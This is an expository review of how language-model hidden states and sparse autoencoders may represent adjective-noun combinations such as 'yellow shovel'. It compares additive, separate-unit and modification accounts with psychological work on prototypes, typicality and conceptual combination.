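# How neural networks represent modified concepts, compared with human conceptual combination

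## Background: modified nouns, prototypes and feature dictionaries

A phrase such as "red apple" or "yellow shovel" expresses a modified concept, which is the concept of a noun changed by another word. The head noun names the kind of thing, and the modifier narrows or changes it. Psychologists have spent fifty years studying how people understand such phrases by forming a new concept from two or more known ones, a process they call conceptual combination. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, handle the same phrases by turning words into long lists of numbers, and researchers who try to interpret those lists have arrived at a similar question.

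A model represents the word "shovel" with one list of numbers when no adjective comes before it and a different list when it follows "yellow". Under what Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) call the union-of-properties hypothesis, the second list contains the first plus something for "yellow". Their measurements on real models, reported in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, went against this hypothesis. The intuition behind it is that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so whatever represents "shovel" in the model should stay, and whatever represents "yellow" should be added. The model might instead have a separate unit for the whole combination, or the adjective might change the noun's representation in a way that depends on the noun.

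### Kinds of adjective

Expecting a sum is more reasonable for some adjectives than for others. Linguists who study meaning sort adjectives by what a speaker may infer from a phrase containing them. *The Lexical Semantics of Adjectives* (Morzycki, 2013) gives the standard tests.

The simplest adjectives are intersective. A red car is anything in both the set of red things and the set of cars, or ‖red car‖ = ‖red‖ ∩ ‖car‖. We can test for this by swapping the noun. If a red car is also a birthday present, it is a red birthday present. In Morzycki's example, a Canadian surgeon who commits arson is therefore also a Canadian arsonist.

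The swap fails for "skilful", because a skilful surgeon who commits arson may be an unskilful arsonist. Linguists call an adjective subsective if it guarantees only that, for example, skilful surgeons are surgeons, ‖skilful surgeon‖ ⊆ ‖surgeon‖. On the view that now prevails, "small" is intersective but needs a comparison class, a set of things to measure against. The noun usually supplies this class, so a small elephant is small for an elephant. Some early formal semanticists instead classed "small" with "skilful", since elephants are animals but a small elephant is not a small animal. English prepositions mark the difference: people say "small *for* an elephant" but "skilful *as* a surgeon". The comparison class can also come from elsewhere in the sentence. *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* (Partee, 2007) compares a really tall snowman built by a two-year-old with one built by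 linguistics students.

This dispute matters less for language models than for semanticists, because on either analysis the word "small" does not determine a size by itself. A model could perhaps add one fixed ingredient, "small for its kind", to every noun, but a later step would still have to combine that ingredient with the noun to get a size.

Privative adjectives go further and seem to cancel the noun. If something is a fake gun, it is not a gun, so the two sets do not overlap: ‖fake gun‖ ∩ ‖gun‖ = ∅. Partee doubts that any adjective works like this. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which would be odd if no fake gun could count as a gun. She also cites evidence from Polish, where speakers can put an adjective and its noun at opposite ends of the sentence if the adjective means "large", "skilful" or "counterfeit", but not if it means "alleged" or "potential", which leave open whether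 the noun applies. So the supposed privatives behave like ordinary adjectives here. She proposes that "fake" makes the hearer stretch "gun" to cover imitations and then picks out the imitations, much as "stone" makes the hearer stretch "lion" to cover statues.

On her account, the modifier changes what the noun means before narrowing it, while on the older view it removes the property that matters most. Neither process looks much like adding "fake" to an unchanged "gun".

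### Prototypes and typicality

People's concepts are graded, unlike sets, which are all or nothing. Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including birds, furniture and tools, from 1 (a very good example of the category) to 7 (a very poor one). When Rosch split the students at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the best-rated item a 1.

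These ratings measure typicality, which is how good an example of a concept people judge an instance to be. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In a later review, *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch pointed out that English speakers can call a penguin, but not a robin, "technically a bird". She also reported that people are faster to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, and that children learn typical members first. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) examined where these differences come from and found that the most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories.

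In most later work, a prototype is a summary of the usual properties of a concept's instances, against which people compare a new instance. Rosch more cautiously defined prototypes through people's judgements of the clearest cases, and called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction". Ratings of this kind rule out some theories of mental representation but are compatible with many others. Similarly, a language model whose outputs match human ratings could represent concepts in many different ways.

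Typicality is also different from membership. Hampton and Jönsson note in *Typicality and Compositionality* that robins and ostriches are both indisputably birds and differ only in typicality. Similarly, a shovel painted yellow is still a shovel, but it may well be a less typical one. For many people the best example of a yellow shovel is probably a child's plastic beach shovel, which is a poor example of a shovel. So a model whose representation of "shovel" shifted a little after "yellow" would not necessarily be making a mistake.

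### Hidden states and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token with a hidden state, which is a vector, or ordered list, of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer updates the hidden states partly with information from other tokens, which is how "yellow" affects the state at "shovel" in "yellow shovel". In the usual left-to-right models, tokens receive no information from later tokens, so the state at "yellow" is the same whatever noun follows. The state at the noun is the first that can combine information from both words.

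Much interpretability research starts from a guess about how these vectors are organised, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature, on this view, is a property of the input that the model itself represents, and each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states. The hidden state is then a weighted sum:

x = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant offset, d_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is present. On the simplest reading, the state for "yellow shovel" includes terms for "shovel", "yellow", grammar and context. The best-known example is from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

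The hypothesis is weaker than this reading suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to vector is linear. They add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A model with a single feature for "yellow shovel" would satisfy the equation just as well as a model with one feature for each word. The phrase is a sum of its parts only if the same "shovel" term appears for shovels of every colour and the same "yellow" term appears for yellow cars and lemons. This condition is harder to state precisely because "feature" is loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any of them.

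They also set out the idea of superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles. Each active feature then produces a weak signal along the directions of some absent features, and the network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

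Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They addressed this problem with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes as the dominant tool for it.

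An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the vectors inside a finished model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes

F(x) = τ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original from the result:

x̂ = W_d F(x) + b_d

The encoder subtracts the constant b_d from the hidden state. For each unit in the dictionary, it then takes a weighted sum of the result, using the weights in W_e, and adds that unit's bias from b_e. The function τ replaces every value that is too low with zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its unit's direction, which is one column of W_d, then sums the results and adds b_d back. The second equation therefore has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with learned quantities in place of the true ones. The dictionary usually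 has far more units than the hidden state has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

With so many directions to choose from, there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum. Sparsity, the demand that only a few units be active at a time, is what narrows the choice. One way to impose it is to train the SAE to minimise

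‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖F(x)‖₁

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the vector and the second is a penalty on the total activation. A larger λ gives more zeros. Another way, called TopK, keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest.

The function τ determines which units count as active. Its simplest form, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, while a variant called JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. Both apply a cutoff to a continuous quantity, so a unit that falls just short counts as inactive. TopK always keeps the same number of units active. As Bolik and colleagues point out, a dictionary that does this cannot activate new units for "yellow" without deactivating others, whatever the underlying model is doing.

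Each learned unit of the dictionary is a latent, and the latents that are on for a word or phrase are its active set. Many authors, including Bricken and colleagues, also call these units features. Bolik and colleagues use "feature" for something that belongs to the model and "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned, which may or may not match a feature. The distinction matters whenever an experiment on phrases gives a surprising result. If a "shovel" latent turns off when "yellow" is added, the model may have changed how it represents the shovel, or it may still represent the shovel as before and the SAE has divided up the vector badly.

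Latents come without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the usual way to label them. Researchers show a language model some texts that activate a latent strongly and some that do not, and ask it what the first group has in common. The answer, such as "Arabic text" or "Byzantine Empire", becomes the label. To test the label, researchers can have a model mark which new texts fit it and check how well the marks match the latent's activity.

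Two other tools do not need a dictionary. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A steering vector is a direction that they add to a hidden state to change what the model does, for example to make it mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Why it matters whether combinations are sums

When researchers use an SAE to explain what a model is doing with a phrase, they list the active latents with their labels, and people naturally read this as a list of properties. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example of this reading, in which "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share one latent for "yellow" while other latents represent the rest of each phrase. If dictionaries work this way, a modest number of latents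 can describe an enormous number of phrases, and a label checked in one phrase can be trusted in the next.

That reading is right only if combinations behave like sums. If "yellow" changes which latents stand for the shovel, a missing "shovel" latent doesn't mean that the model isn't representing the shovel. Someone looking for the two parts may also find neither if the dictionary has a separate latent for a common combination.

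The uses that Bricken and colleagues hoped for depend on the same assumption. They wanted to detect when particular features activate in a network, including features relevant to safety, and to change its behaviour predictably by turning features up or down. In two large evaluations, SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts the researcher had specified beforehand, and in one of the two they also did worse at steering towards them. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. But a researcher who uses a dictionary this way has no list of expected properties to compare with the latents, and so has little chance of noticing when an adjective has switched one of them off.

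## Three accounts of a modified concept, and what each predicts

Write h(AN) for the hidden state at a noun N that follows an adjective A, so that h(yellow shovel) is the state at "shovel" in "yellow shovel". Three simple accounts relate this state to the two words. On the additive account,

h(AN) = a + n

where a is a fixed vector for the adjective and n is a fixed vector for the noun. "Yellow" then contributes the same thing to "yellow shovel" as to "yellow lemon". On the separate-unit account,

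h(AN) = v_AN

where v_AN is a vector that the model has learned for this one combination. Knowing the vectors for "yellow lemon" and "red shovel" is no help in working it out. On the modification account,

h(AN) = f_A(n)

where f_A is an operation that belongs to the adjective, and what it does depends on the noun.

These formulas overlap unless f_A is restricted. If f_A only adds a to every noun, the modification account is the same as the additive one. If f_A can be any function, it could be a lookup table with one entry per noun, which is the separate-unit account. The modification account is therefore distinct only if f_A shifts different nouns differently, by a rule that also works for new nouns.

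### Adjectives as operations

Researchers worked out simple versions of these formulas before the current language models existed, when they were trying to build vectors for phrases out of vectors for words. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, divided the possible formulas into additive and multiplicative ones. If u is the adjective's vector and v the noun's, the general additive formula for the phrase vector p is

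p = Au + Bv

where A and B are matrices that stay the same for every phrase. The matrices make this look more flexible than a plain sum, but Au still depends only on the adjective and Bv only on the noun, so it is a case of the additive account.

The multiplicative formula is p = Cuv, where C is a three-way array of weights. Each number in p is a weighted sum of products, with one factor from the adjective and one from the noun. The simplest case multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, p_i = u_i v_i. Whereas adding the vectors gives something like the union of the two words' features, this product gives something like their intersection, because an entry that is zero for either word is zero for the phrase.

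Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, did without a vector for the adjective. They gave each adjective a matrix of its own, which acts on the noun:

p = Bv

Their reason was that even "red" combines with nouns in different ways. A red Ferrari is red on the outside, a red watermelon on the inside, and a red traffic light only in its signal. They hoped the matrix for "green" would produce colour features from the features of physical objects, as in "green chair", and political features from those of some abstract things, as in "green initiative". The adjective's matrix B shifts the noun's vector v by Bv − v, which depends on the noun. Bv is close to the multiplicative formula, Cuv, since fixing the adjective u leaves a matrix, Cu, that acts on v. Psychologists' selective modification model has a similar form, with the adjective altering one attribute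 of the noun's prototype, such as its colour.

### Separate units or shared parts

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) uses coloured-shape examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe to compare ways of storing combinations in a layer of neurons that are either on or off. With three shapes and five colours, a local code has one neuron for each coloured shape, or 3 × 5 = 15. This is a small example of the separate-unit account. A compositional code has one neuron for each shape and one for each colour, or 3 + 5 = 8, and two of them are on at a time. For 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns, the local code would need 10 million neurons, compared with 11,000 for the compositional code.

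The local code also ignores similarity, as Smolensky observes in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. The neuron for a red circle has no more in common with the neuron for an orange circle than with the one for a green square, so nothing a network learns about one carries over to another.

Lack of space is a weaker objection to separate units than it seems. Olah's third example is a dense code, in which each coloured shape has its own pattern across only four neurons. Four neurons have 16 patterns, which is enough for all 15 shapes. In general, m neurons can store only about m features if any of them can occur together, but exponentially many if only one occurs at a time. However, a later layer needs a nonlinear step to read a dense code, and usually cannot pick out even a single colour with a weighted sum. A hidden state at a noun has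 to represent mainly one phrase, so a model might well have room for many common combinations. Learning is a more serious difficulty, because a model that relied on separate units alone would have no vector for a phrase absent from its training text.

Olah also points out that a probe for "red" would work perfectly on the local code by adding up the three neurons for red shapes, even though the code has no "red" feature, only features for red circles, red squares and so on. A probe for "shovel" could therefore succeed on the state for "yellow shovel" even if the separate-unit account is correct.

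### What a weighted sum cannot read from an additive code

Separate units do have one clear advantage over shared parts. They let a neuron in the next layer respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles and white circles, which is impossible with an additive code. With the local code, the neuron only needs a weight of 1 on each of the two wanted units and 0 on the rest.

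To see why, let b, w, c and t be the vectors for black, white, circle and triangle. Then

(b + c) + (w + t) = (b + t) + (w + c)

because both sides contain the same four vectors. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its input, u · x, and responds if the result is above a threshold θ. If it responds to black circles and to white triangles, then u · (b + c) and u · (w + t) are both above θ, and together they come to more than 2θ. If it ignores black triangles and white circles, then u · (b + t) and u · (w + c) are at most θ each, and together they come to at most 2θ. But the two totals are equal, so the neuron cannot do both. The argument assumes nothing about the four vectors, and extra dimensions do not help.

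Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, notes the same problem with the two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by. If the vector for each string is the sum of a vector for its first letter and a vector for its second, the four string vectors are linearly dependent whatever letter vectors one picks, meaning that one of them is always a weighted sum of the other three.

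Yellow lemons and red strawberries have their normal colours, while red lemons and yellow strawberries do not. If each phrase's hidden state is the sum of a fixed part for the colour and a fixed part for the fruit, then by the argument above, no linear probe can separate the two normal phrases from the two odd ones. If a linear probe does separate them, the hidden states contain something besides these two parts.

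### The binding problem

A related difficulty arises when one vector has to represent two objects. Under addition, a red circle beside a blue square gives red + circle + blue + square, and a blue circle beside a red square gives the same sum. The vector encodes all four properties but does not encode which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. It matters less for a hidden state at a noun, which mostly represents one phrase, than for a state that summarises a whole sentence or picture.

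Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a representation retains about which features belong to which object. For each scene, a feature code F lists the features present, and an object code O lists the objects. The binding information in a representation Z is the mutual information I(O; Z), the number of bits that Z provides about the objects. They subtract I(F; Z) to remove what the features alone would explain. Suppose the only possible scenes are the two with the circle and the square, and both are equally likely. All four features are present in both scenes, so F provides no information, and there is one bit to learn about the objects, which a sum of the four feature vectors does not contain.

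Vision transformers are image models built much like language models. By this measure, their single summary vector for an image contained less than half of the binding information in scenes with several objects. The information it did contain was largely quadratic, meaning that reading it requires multiplying the vector's entries together. The vectors for the separate patches of the image together contained nearly all of the binding information.

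### Tensor products

Smolensky proposed a solution that keeps addition but changes what gets added. The tensor product of two vectors f and r, written f ⊗ r, is the table of all products f_i r_j of an entry of one with an entry of the other. In Smolensky's terms, f represents a filler, such as a word, and r represents the role it plays, such as being the subject of a sentence. A whole structure is the sum of its bound pairs:

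h = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

In the coloured shapes example, the colours are fillers and the shapes are roles. If red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), circle = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1), then red ⊗ circle is a two-by-two table with a 1 in the top left corner, and blue ⊗ square has a 1 in the bottom right. Their sum has 1s on one diagonal, while a blue circle with a red square gives 1s on the other. Multiplying the first sum by the circle vector cancels the square's entry and returns (1, 0), so the circle is red. Fillers can be recovered exactly for any set of roles whose vectors are linearly independent, as long as each role has only one filler.

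In this example each cell of the table corresponds to one coloured shape, so the result is the local code again. The scheme becomes more useful when the vectors overlap. The dot product of two bound pairs, which measures their similarity, equals the dot product of the fillers multiplied by that of the roles. If the vectors for red and orange have a dot product of 0.8, then so do those for "red circle" and "orange circle", provided the circle vector has length 1. A network could therefore generalise from one to the other, which it could not do if each coloured shape had its own neuron. The drawback is size, since two vectors of 1,000 numbers produce a table of a million.

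A tensor product code is still a sum, so whether it counts as additive depends on the choice of units. It does if "red circle" is a single concept, but not if "red" and "circle" are separate concepts. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) think language models are unlikely to treat every bound pair as its own concept, because that would require an enormous vocabulary of concepts. However, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) built working SAEs out of tensor products by giving each pair, such as "actor as subject", its own latent. A good SAE is therefore compatible with either description. Huang and colleagues note more generally that one analysis may treat "human" as a feature, while another may treat it as an object with features such as "mammal" and "bipedal". We therefore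 have to choose the units before asking whether modified concepts are sums, and here they are the modifier and the head noun.

The choice of roles also matters. McCoy and colleagues edited a language model's hidden states for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the role of subject adjective to the role of object adjective. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In such a scheme, each word is bound to its own role, and the phrase "clever doctor" is the sum of the two bound pairs. The code specifies who is clever, but "clever" adds the same vector for a doctor as for a thief. This solves the binding problem but keeps the additive account of the phrase and its limits, since Smolensky's two-letter strings have position roles too. The phrase departs from the additive account only if the code multiplies the adjective by the noun itself, as in clever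 ⊗ doctor.

### Other ways to combine vectors

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys several mechanisms, including tensor products. Its arguments are theoretical and use idealised vectors, but they show how each mechanism could mislead someone searching a model for features.

One family combines vectors by means of matrices. To store the ordered pair (x, y), a network can compute Ax + By with two different fixed matrices, so that (x, y) and (y, x) come out differently. Attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, do something similar, though with added nonlinearities and with matrices that may carry over only part of a vector. An attention layer might build the state at "shovel" as

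h = n + My

where y is the vector for "yellow" and M is the layer's matrix. This is a plain sum, but My points in a different direction from y. Anyone who looked in the state at "shovel" for the direction that represents "yellow" at the word "yellow" itself would not find it.

Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They argue that if a network has m features and stores pairs as x + Ay, an SAE will probably learn 2m latents, one for each feature v and one for each echo Av. Echoes could also make a model harder to control. A direction that detects toxic text well might be an echo of the previous word, while the current word's direction has more influence on what the model writes next.

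A second family spreads the relation over several tokens. A hidden state can contain a pointer, a vector that encodes the position of another token. Two tokens can also carry matching tags, meaning that a particular matrix maps both hidden states to nearly the same vector. The matching tags would then link "yellow" to "shovel", and the state at "shovel" need not contain a colour. None of the three formulas covers this case, because the model has not yet combined the two words in a single hidden state. Tags may also vary almost arbitrarily from one text to the next, which would leave no pattern for an SAE or a probe to find.

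The remaining mechanisms use products. The tensor product of two vectors of n numbers has n² entries, so a network would have to compress it back to n entries. A variant for vectors of 0s and 1s computes r = x ⊕ P(y), where P reorders the entries of y and ⊕ gives 1 wherever exactly one of the two entries is 1. This variant needs very large vectors to work reliably. Products also increase the number of possible features. If each word is a sum of features from a list of m, their product is a sum over pairs of features, and there are m² possible pairs. A list of 10,000 features gives 100 million pairs.

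Most of these pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each word may be common enough to get a latent while the pair is not. They call such hidden features "dark matter". Pairs common enough to be learned would show up as narrow versions of one concept. For example, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has separate latents for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in text about poetry. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a dictionary that represents such combinations with explicit interaction terms.

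### Predictions

The three accounts lead to different expectations about measurements on hidden states.

| | Additive: h(AN) = a + n | Separate-unit: h(AN) = v_AN | Modification: h(AN) = f_A(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the adjective's offset the same across nouns? | Yes | No, and its value for some nouns does not help to predict it for others | No, but a rule learned from some nouns predicts it for others |
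| Are the noun's features kept? | Yes, all of them | Not necessarily, though a probe may still detect the noun | In part, depending on the adjective and the noun |
| How large is the interaction? | Zero | Large for every combination | Variable, probably smaller for "yellow" than for "fake" |
| What would a dictionary contain? | A latent for "yellow" and a latent for "shovel", both active in the phrase | A latent for "yellow shovel" | Noun latents that grow, shrink or switch off after the adjective, or several narrow versions of "yellow" |

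The interaction is what remains of a phrase's representation after one has added up the separate contributions of modifier and noun. Four phrases are enough to measure it:

h(yellow shovel) − h(red shovel) − h(yellow lemon) + h(red lemon)

The additive account predicts a result of zero, because all the terms cancel. Comparing phrases with phrases is safer than subtracting the state for "shovel" alone, because the difference between "shovel" and "yellow shovel" also includes the effect that any preceding word would have.

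Even when sums explain most of the variance in a model's vectors, this is weak evidence for the additive account, because a small interaction can still matter. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They used scenes with two objects, each defined by properties such as colour and shape. Sums of vectors for the single properties accounted for up to 84% of the variance in the caption vectors and 71% in the image vectors. When they subtracted these sums from the caption vectors, a probe's accuracy at naming the properties fell from 100% to 6%, but its accuracy at naming the objects fell only from 100% to 99%. The remainder was therefore enough to tell which colour went with which shape.

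The same experiments show how to tell the separate-unit account from the modification account. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the properties in a scene, then tested them on combinations left out of training. The predicted image vectors represented the properties well, but they identified the right combination for no more than 20% of the new objects. The researchers conclude that CLIP more or less memorises combinations. They also trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes that covered enough of the possible combinations. For these models, a formula that included products of property vectors predicted new combinations well, while a purely additive formula failed. A network can apparently learn either kind of code, depending on its training.

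The last row of the table is the hardest to test, because SAE latents may not match the model's own features. One remedy is to test SAEs on data whose true features are known. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial vectors that were sums of up to 100 known features.

### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

The proof about black circles and white triangles applies only to a single weighted sum of the original code. Two neurons with a cutoff can produce the response that such a sum cannot. Let black, white, circle and triangle each be 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. One neuron computes ReLU(black + circle − 1), which is 1 for a black circle and 0 for the other three combinations. The other computes ReLU(white + triangle − 1), which is 1 only for a white triangle. Adding their outputs gives 1 for black circles and white triangles, and 0 for white circles and black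 triangles.

Language models have many neurons of roughly this kind in every layer. A model could therefore store "yellow" and "shovel" as a plain sum and infer in a later layer that the shovel is probably plastic. Being plastic is an emergent property, one that people attribute to the combination but to neither of its parts. Similarly, a model could store "fake gun" as "fake" plus "gun" and only later compute that it will not fire. Correct answers about yellow shovels and fake guns show that a model combines the two words somewhere, but they are consistent with all three accounts of the hidden state at the noun.

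Experiments that change a model's hidden states and then observe its behaviour have the same difficulty. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder's decoder is linear, but later computation can still make the effects of two latents reinforce or suppress each other. So an interaction in the model's output may have arisen well after the layer where the researcher intervened.

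Measuring the hidden states directly avoids this problem, but each measurement applies to only one layer. Once a neuron that detects "yellow" together with "shovel" has added its output to the hidden state, the state contains a term that neither word would contribute alone. The additive account could therefore be true at one layer and false at the next.

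## Typicality experiments: how an adjective changes a noun's prototype

Psychologists cannot read a hidden state from a person, so they study conceptual combination through people's judgements, often ratings of typicality. An early difficulty came from a striped apple. In *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts* (1981), Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith asked how two graded concepts could combine into one. Graded concepts cannot simply overlap as ordinary sets do, and most supporters of prototypes took their rule for combining them from fuzzy set theory. This theory gives each object x a degree of membership c(x) between 0 and 1, and its rule for "and" takes the lower of two degrees:

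c_striped apple(x) = min(c_striped(x), c_apple(x))

Suppose an apple with clear stripes is striped to degree .8 but is so odd that it is an apple only to degree .3. Under the rule, it is a striped apple to degree .3, so it is no better an example of a striped apple than of an apple. Yet it seems to be an excellent example of a striped apple. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, use the same numbers to explain Osherson and Smith's second objection. If the object belongs to the category "apple" to degree .3, it belongs to the category "not an apple" to degree .7. The rule then makes it an "apple that is not an apple" to degree .3, although nothing can be an apple that is not an apple to any degree.

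These objections rested on the two psychologists' own intuitions, so they collected ratings. Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, showed 48 pictures to three groups of 20 people, who rated on a ten-point scale how well each picture fitted an adjective, a noun or the whole phrase, with one group for each. When the adjective was unlikely for the noun, as in a picture of a brown apple, the ratings averaged 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the phrase. The phrase rating was almost five points above the minimum of the other two. For pictures like that of a red apple, the averages were 8.50, 7.81 and 8.87. Multiplying or averaging the adjective and noun ratings did not predict the phrase rating either. Taking the higher of the two came close for pictures like the red apple but not for those like the brown one, and fuzzy set theory already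 uses that rule for "or".

Hampton (1996), in *Conceptual combination*, argues that any rule whose only inputs are the two degrees will fail, because the answer also depends on how the concepts are related. For instance, a good example of poultry is a poor example of a bird, but still a good example of a bird that is poultry. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, replaced fuzzy logic with supervaluation theory, which considers all the ways of making a vague word precise. This solved most of the problems from 1981, presumably including the apple that is not an apple. The striped apple remained a problem, because anything that counts as a striped apple when the words are made precise also counts as an apple.

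Hampton and Jönsson's distinction between typicality and membership offers one possible solution. A rule about membership can count a striped apple as a full member of both "apple" and "striped apple". But such a rule does not explain the ratings, because people rated typicality, and the phrase consistently changed their ratings.

### The selective modification model

Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, replaced attempts to combine two scores with a selective modification model. In this model, the adjective first changes the noun's prototype, and people then compare the object with the changed prototype.

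A prototype in this model has attributes, such as colour and shape, and each attribute has possible values, such as red and green. Each value has a number of votes, which stands for its salience. Red gets more votes than green in the prototype of "apple" because red apples are more common, and also more than in the prototype of "brick" because the red of an apple is easier to see. Each attribute also has a diagnosticity, a weight for how well it separates the concept's instances from those of competing concepts. Objects have attributes and votes too, but no diagnosticities. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers:

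| Attribute | Diagnosticity for "apple" | Prototype of "apple" | A red apple | A brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | red 25, green 5 | red 30 | brown 30 |
| Shape | 0.5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 | round 20 | round 20 |
| Texture | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 30 | smooth 30 |

The typicality of an object is its similarity to the prototype. To calculate this, the model uses the contrast rule that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977, which rewards shared features and penalises features that only one side has. For a prototype P and an object O,

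Sim(P, O) = Σ v_i (a · shared_i − b · prototype only_i − c · object only_i)

where i runs over the attributes, v_i is the diagnosticity of attribute i, the three quantities in the bracket are numbers of votes, and a, b and c are weights. Set all three weights to 1. On colour, the red apple shares 25 red votes with the prototype. The prototype has 5 green votes that the object lacks, and the object has 5 more red votes than the prototype. With the other two attributes, its score as an "apple" is

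1(25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5(15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25(25 − 5 − 5) = 21.25

The brown apple shares no colour votes with the prototype, so its score is

1(0 − 30 − 30) + 0.5(15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25(25 − 5 − 5) = −53.75

A red apple with a bumpy skin mismatches as completely on texture as the brown apple does on colour, but it still scores 2.5 because texture is less diagnostic and so has only a quarter of the weight.

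An adjective then does three things. It selects the matching attribute of the noun, moves all the votes on that attribute to the value it names, and raises the attribute's diagnosticity. "Red" moves the 5 green votes to red and, in this example, doubles the diagnosticity of colour from 1 to 2. The reason for the increase is that the competing concepts change. People may distinguish apples from oranges in many ways, but only colour distinguishes red apples from green ones. The scores are now:

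| Object | As an "apple" | As a "red apple" | As a "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
| Brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

Both apples fit their own phrase better than they fit the noun, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. The effect is 45 points for the red apple and 120 for the brown one, in line with the larger effect that Smith and Osherson found for unlikely adjectives. The table shows why. Both apples have the same score for their own phrase, since "red" and "brown" each get all 30 colour votes, but the brown apple has a much lower score as an "apple".

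Hampton objects that the model is more complicated than necessary, because moving the votes is enough to produce the effect. This is true of the example, where the two effects would be 15 and 90 points without the doubling. Doubling the diagnosticity without moving the votes would make the brown apple a worse "brown apple" than "apple". The extra weight on colour is there to stop a well-formed brown apple from counting as a better "red apple" than a misshapen red one. But the greater this weight, the more a strawberry or tomato resembles a red apple. Hampton concludes that the model suits judgements of typicality but would do badly at deciding what belongs to a category.

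### The model as an operation on vectors

We can write a prototype as a vector with one entry for each value. The colour entries for "apple", in the order red, green, brown, are (25, 5, 0). "Red" turns them into (30, 0, 0), a change of (5, −5, 0). If the prototype of "lime" had all 30 of its colour votes on green, "red" would change it by (30, −30, 0). The change depends on the noun, even in this simple model, because "red" overwrites the noun's original colour. Each adjective is then a matrix, like those of Baroni and Zamparelli. The matrix for "red" adds up the colour entries, puts the total under red and leaves everything outside colour unchanged.

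Overwriting can nevertheless look exactly like addition. Take the comparison of four phrases that tests for an interaction:

red apple − brown apple − red lime + brown lime

The colour entries are (30, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 30) − (30, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 30), which come to zero, and all the other entries cancel as well. So if two nouns have equally many colour votes, and the adjectives raise diagnosticity equally, the selective modification model passes a test meant to detect additive representations. The two accounts still differ on the red lime, which keeps all of its green under plain addition but none under selective modification.

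Smith and colleagues themselves found a case where the adjective should perhaps leave some of the noun's old value in place. Suppose people find an object halfway in shape between a ball and a block equally typical of both. It seems a better "round block" than "round ball" because it is round for a block. If "round" replaced the noun's usual shape completely, the object would fit both phrases equally well, unless balls and blocks had different numbers of shape votes. The researchers suggest that the adjective may leave a few votes where they were. The most typical round block would then be slightly square, but they had not tested this prediction.

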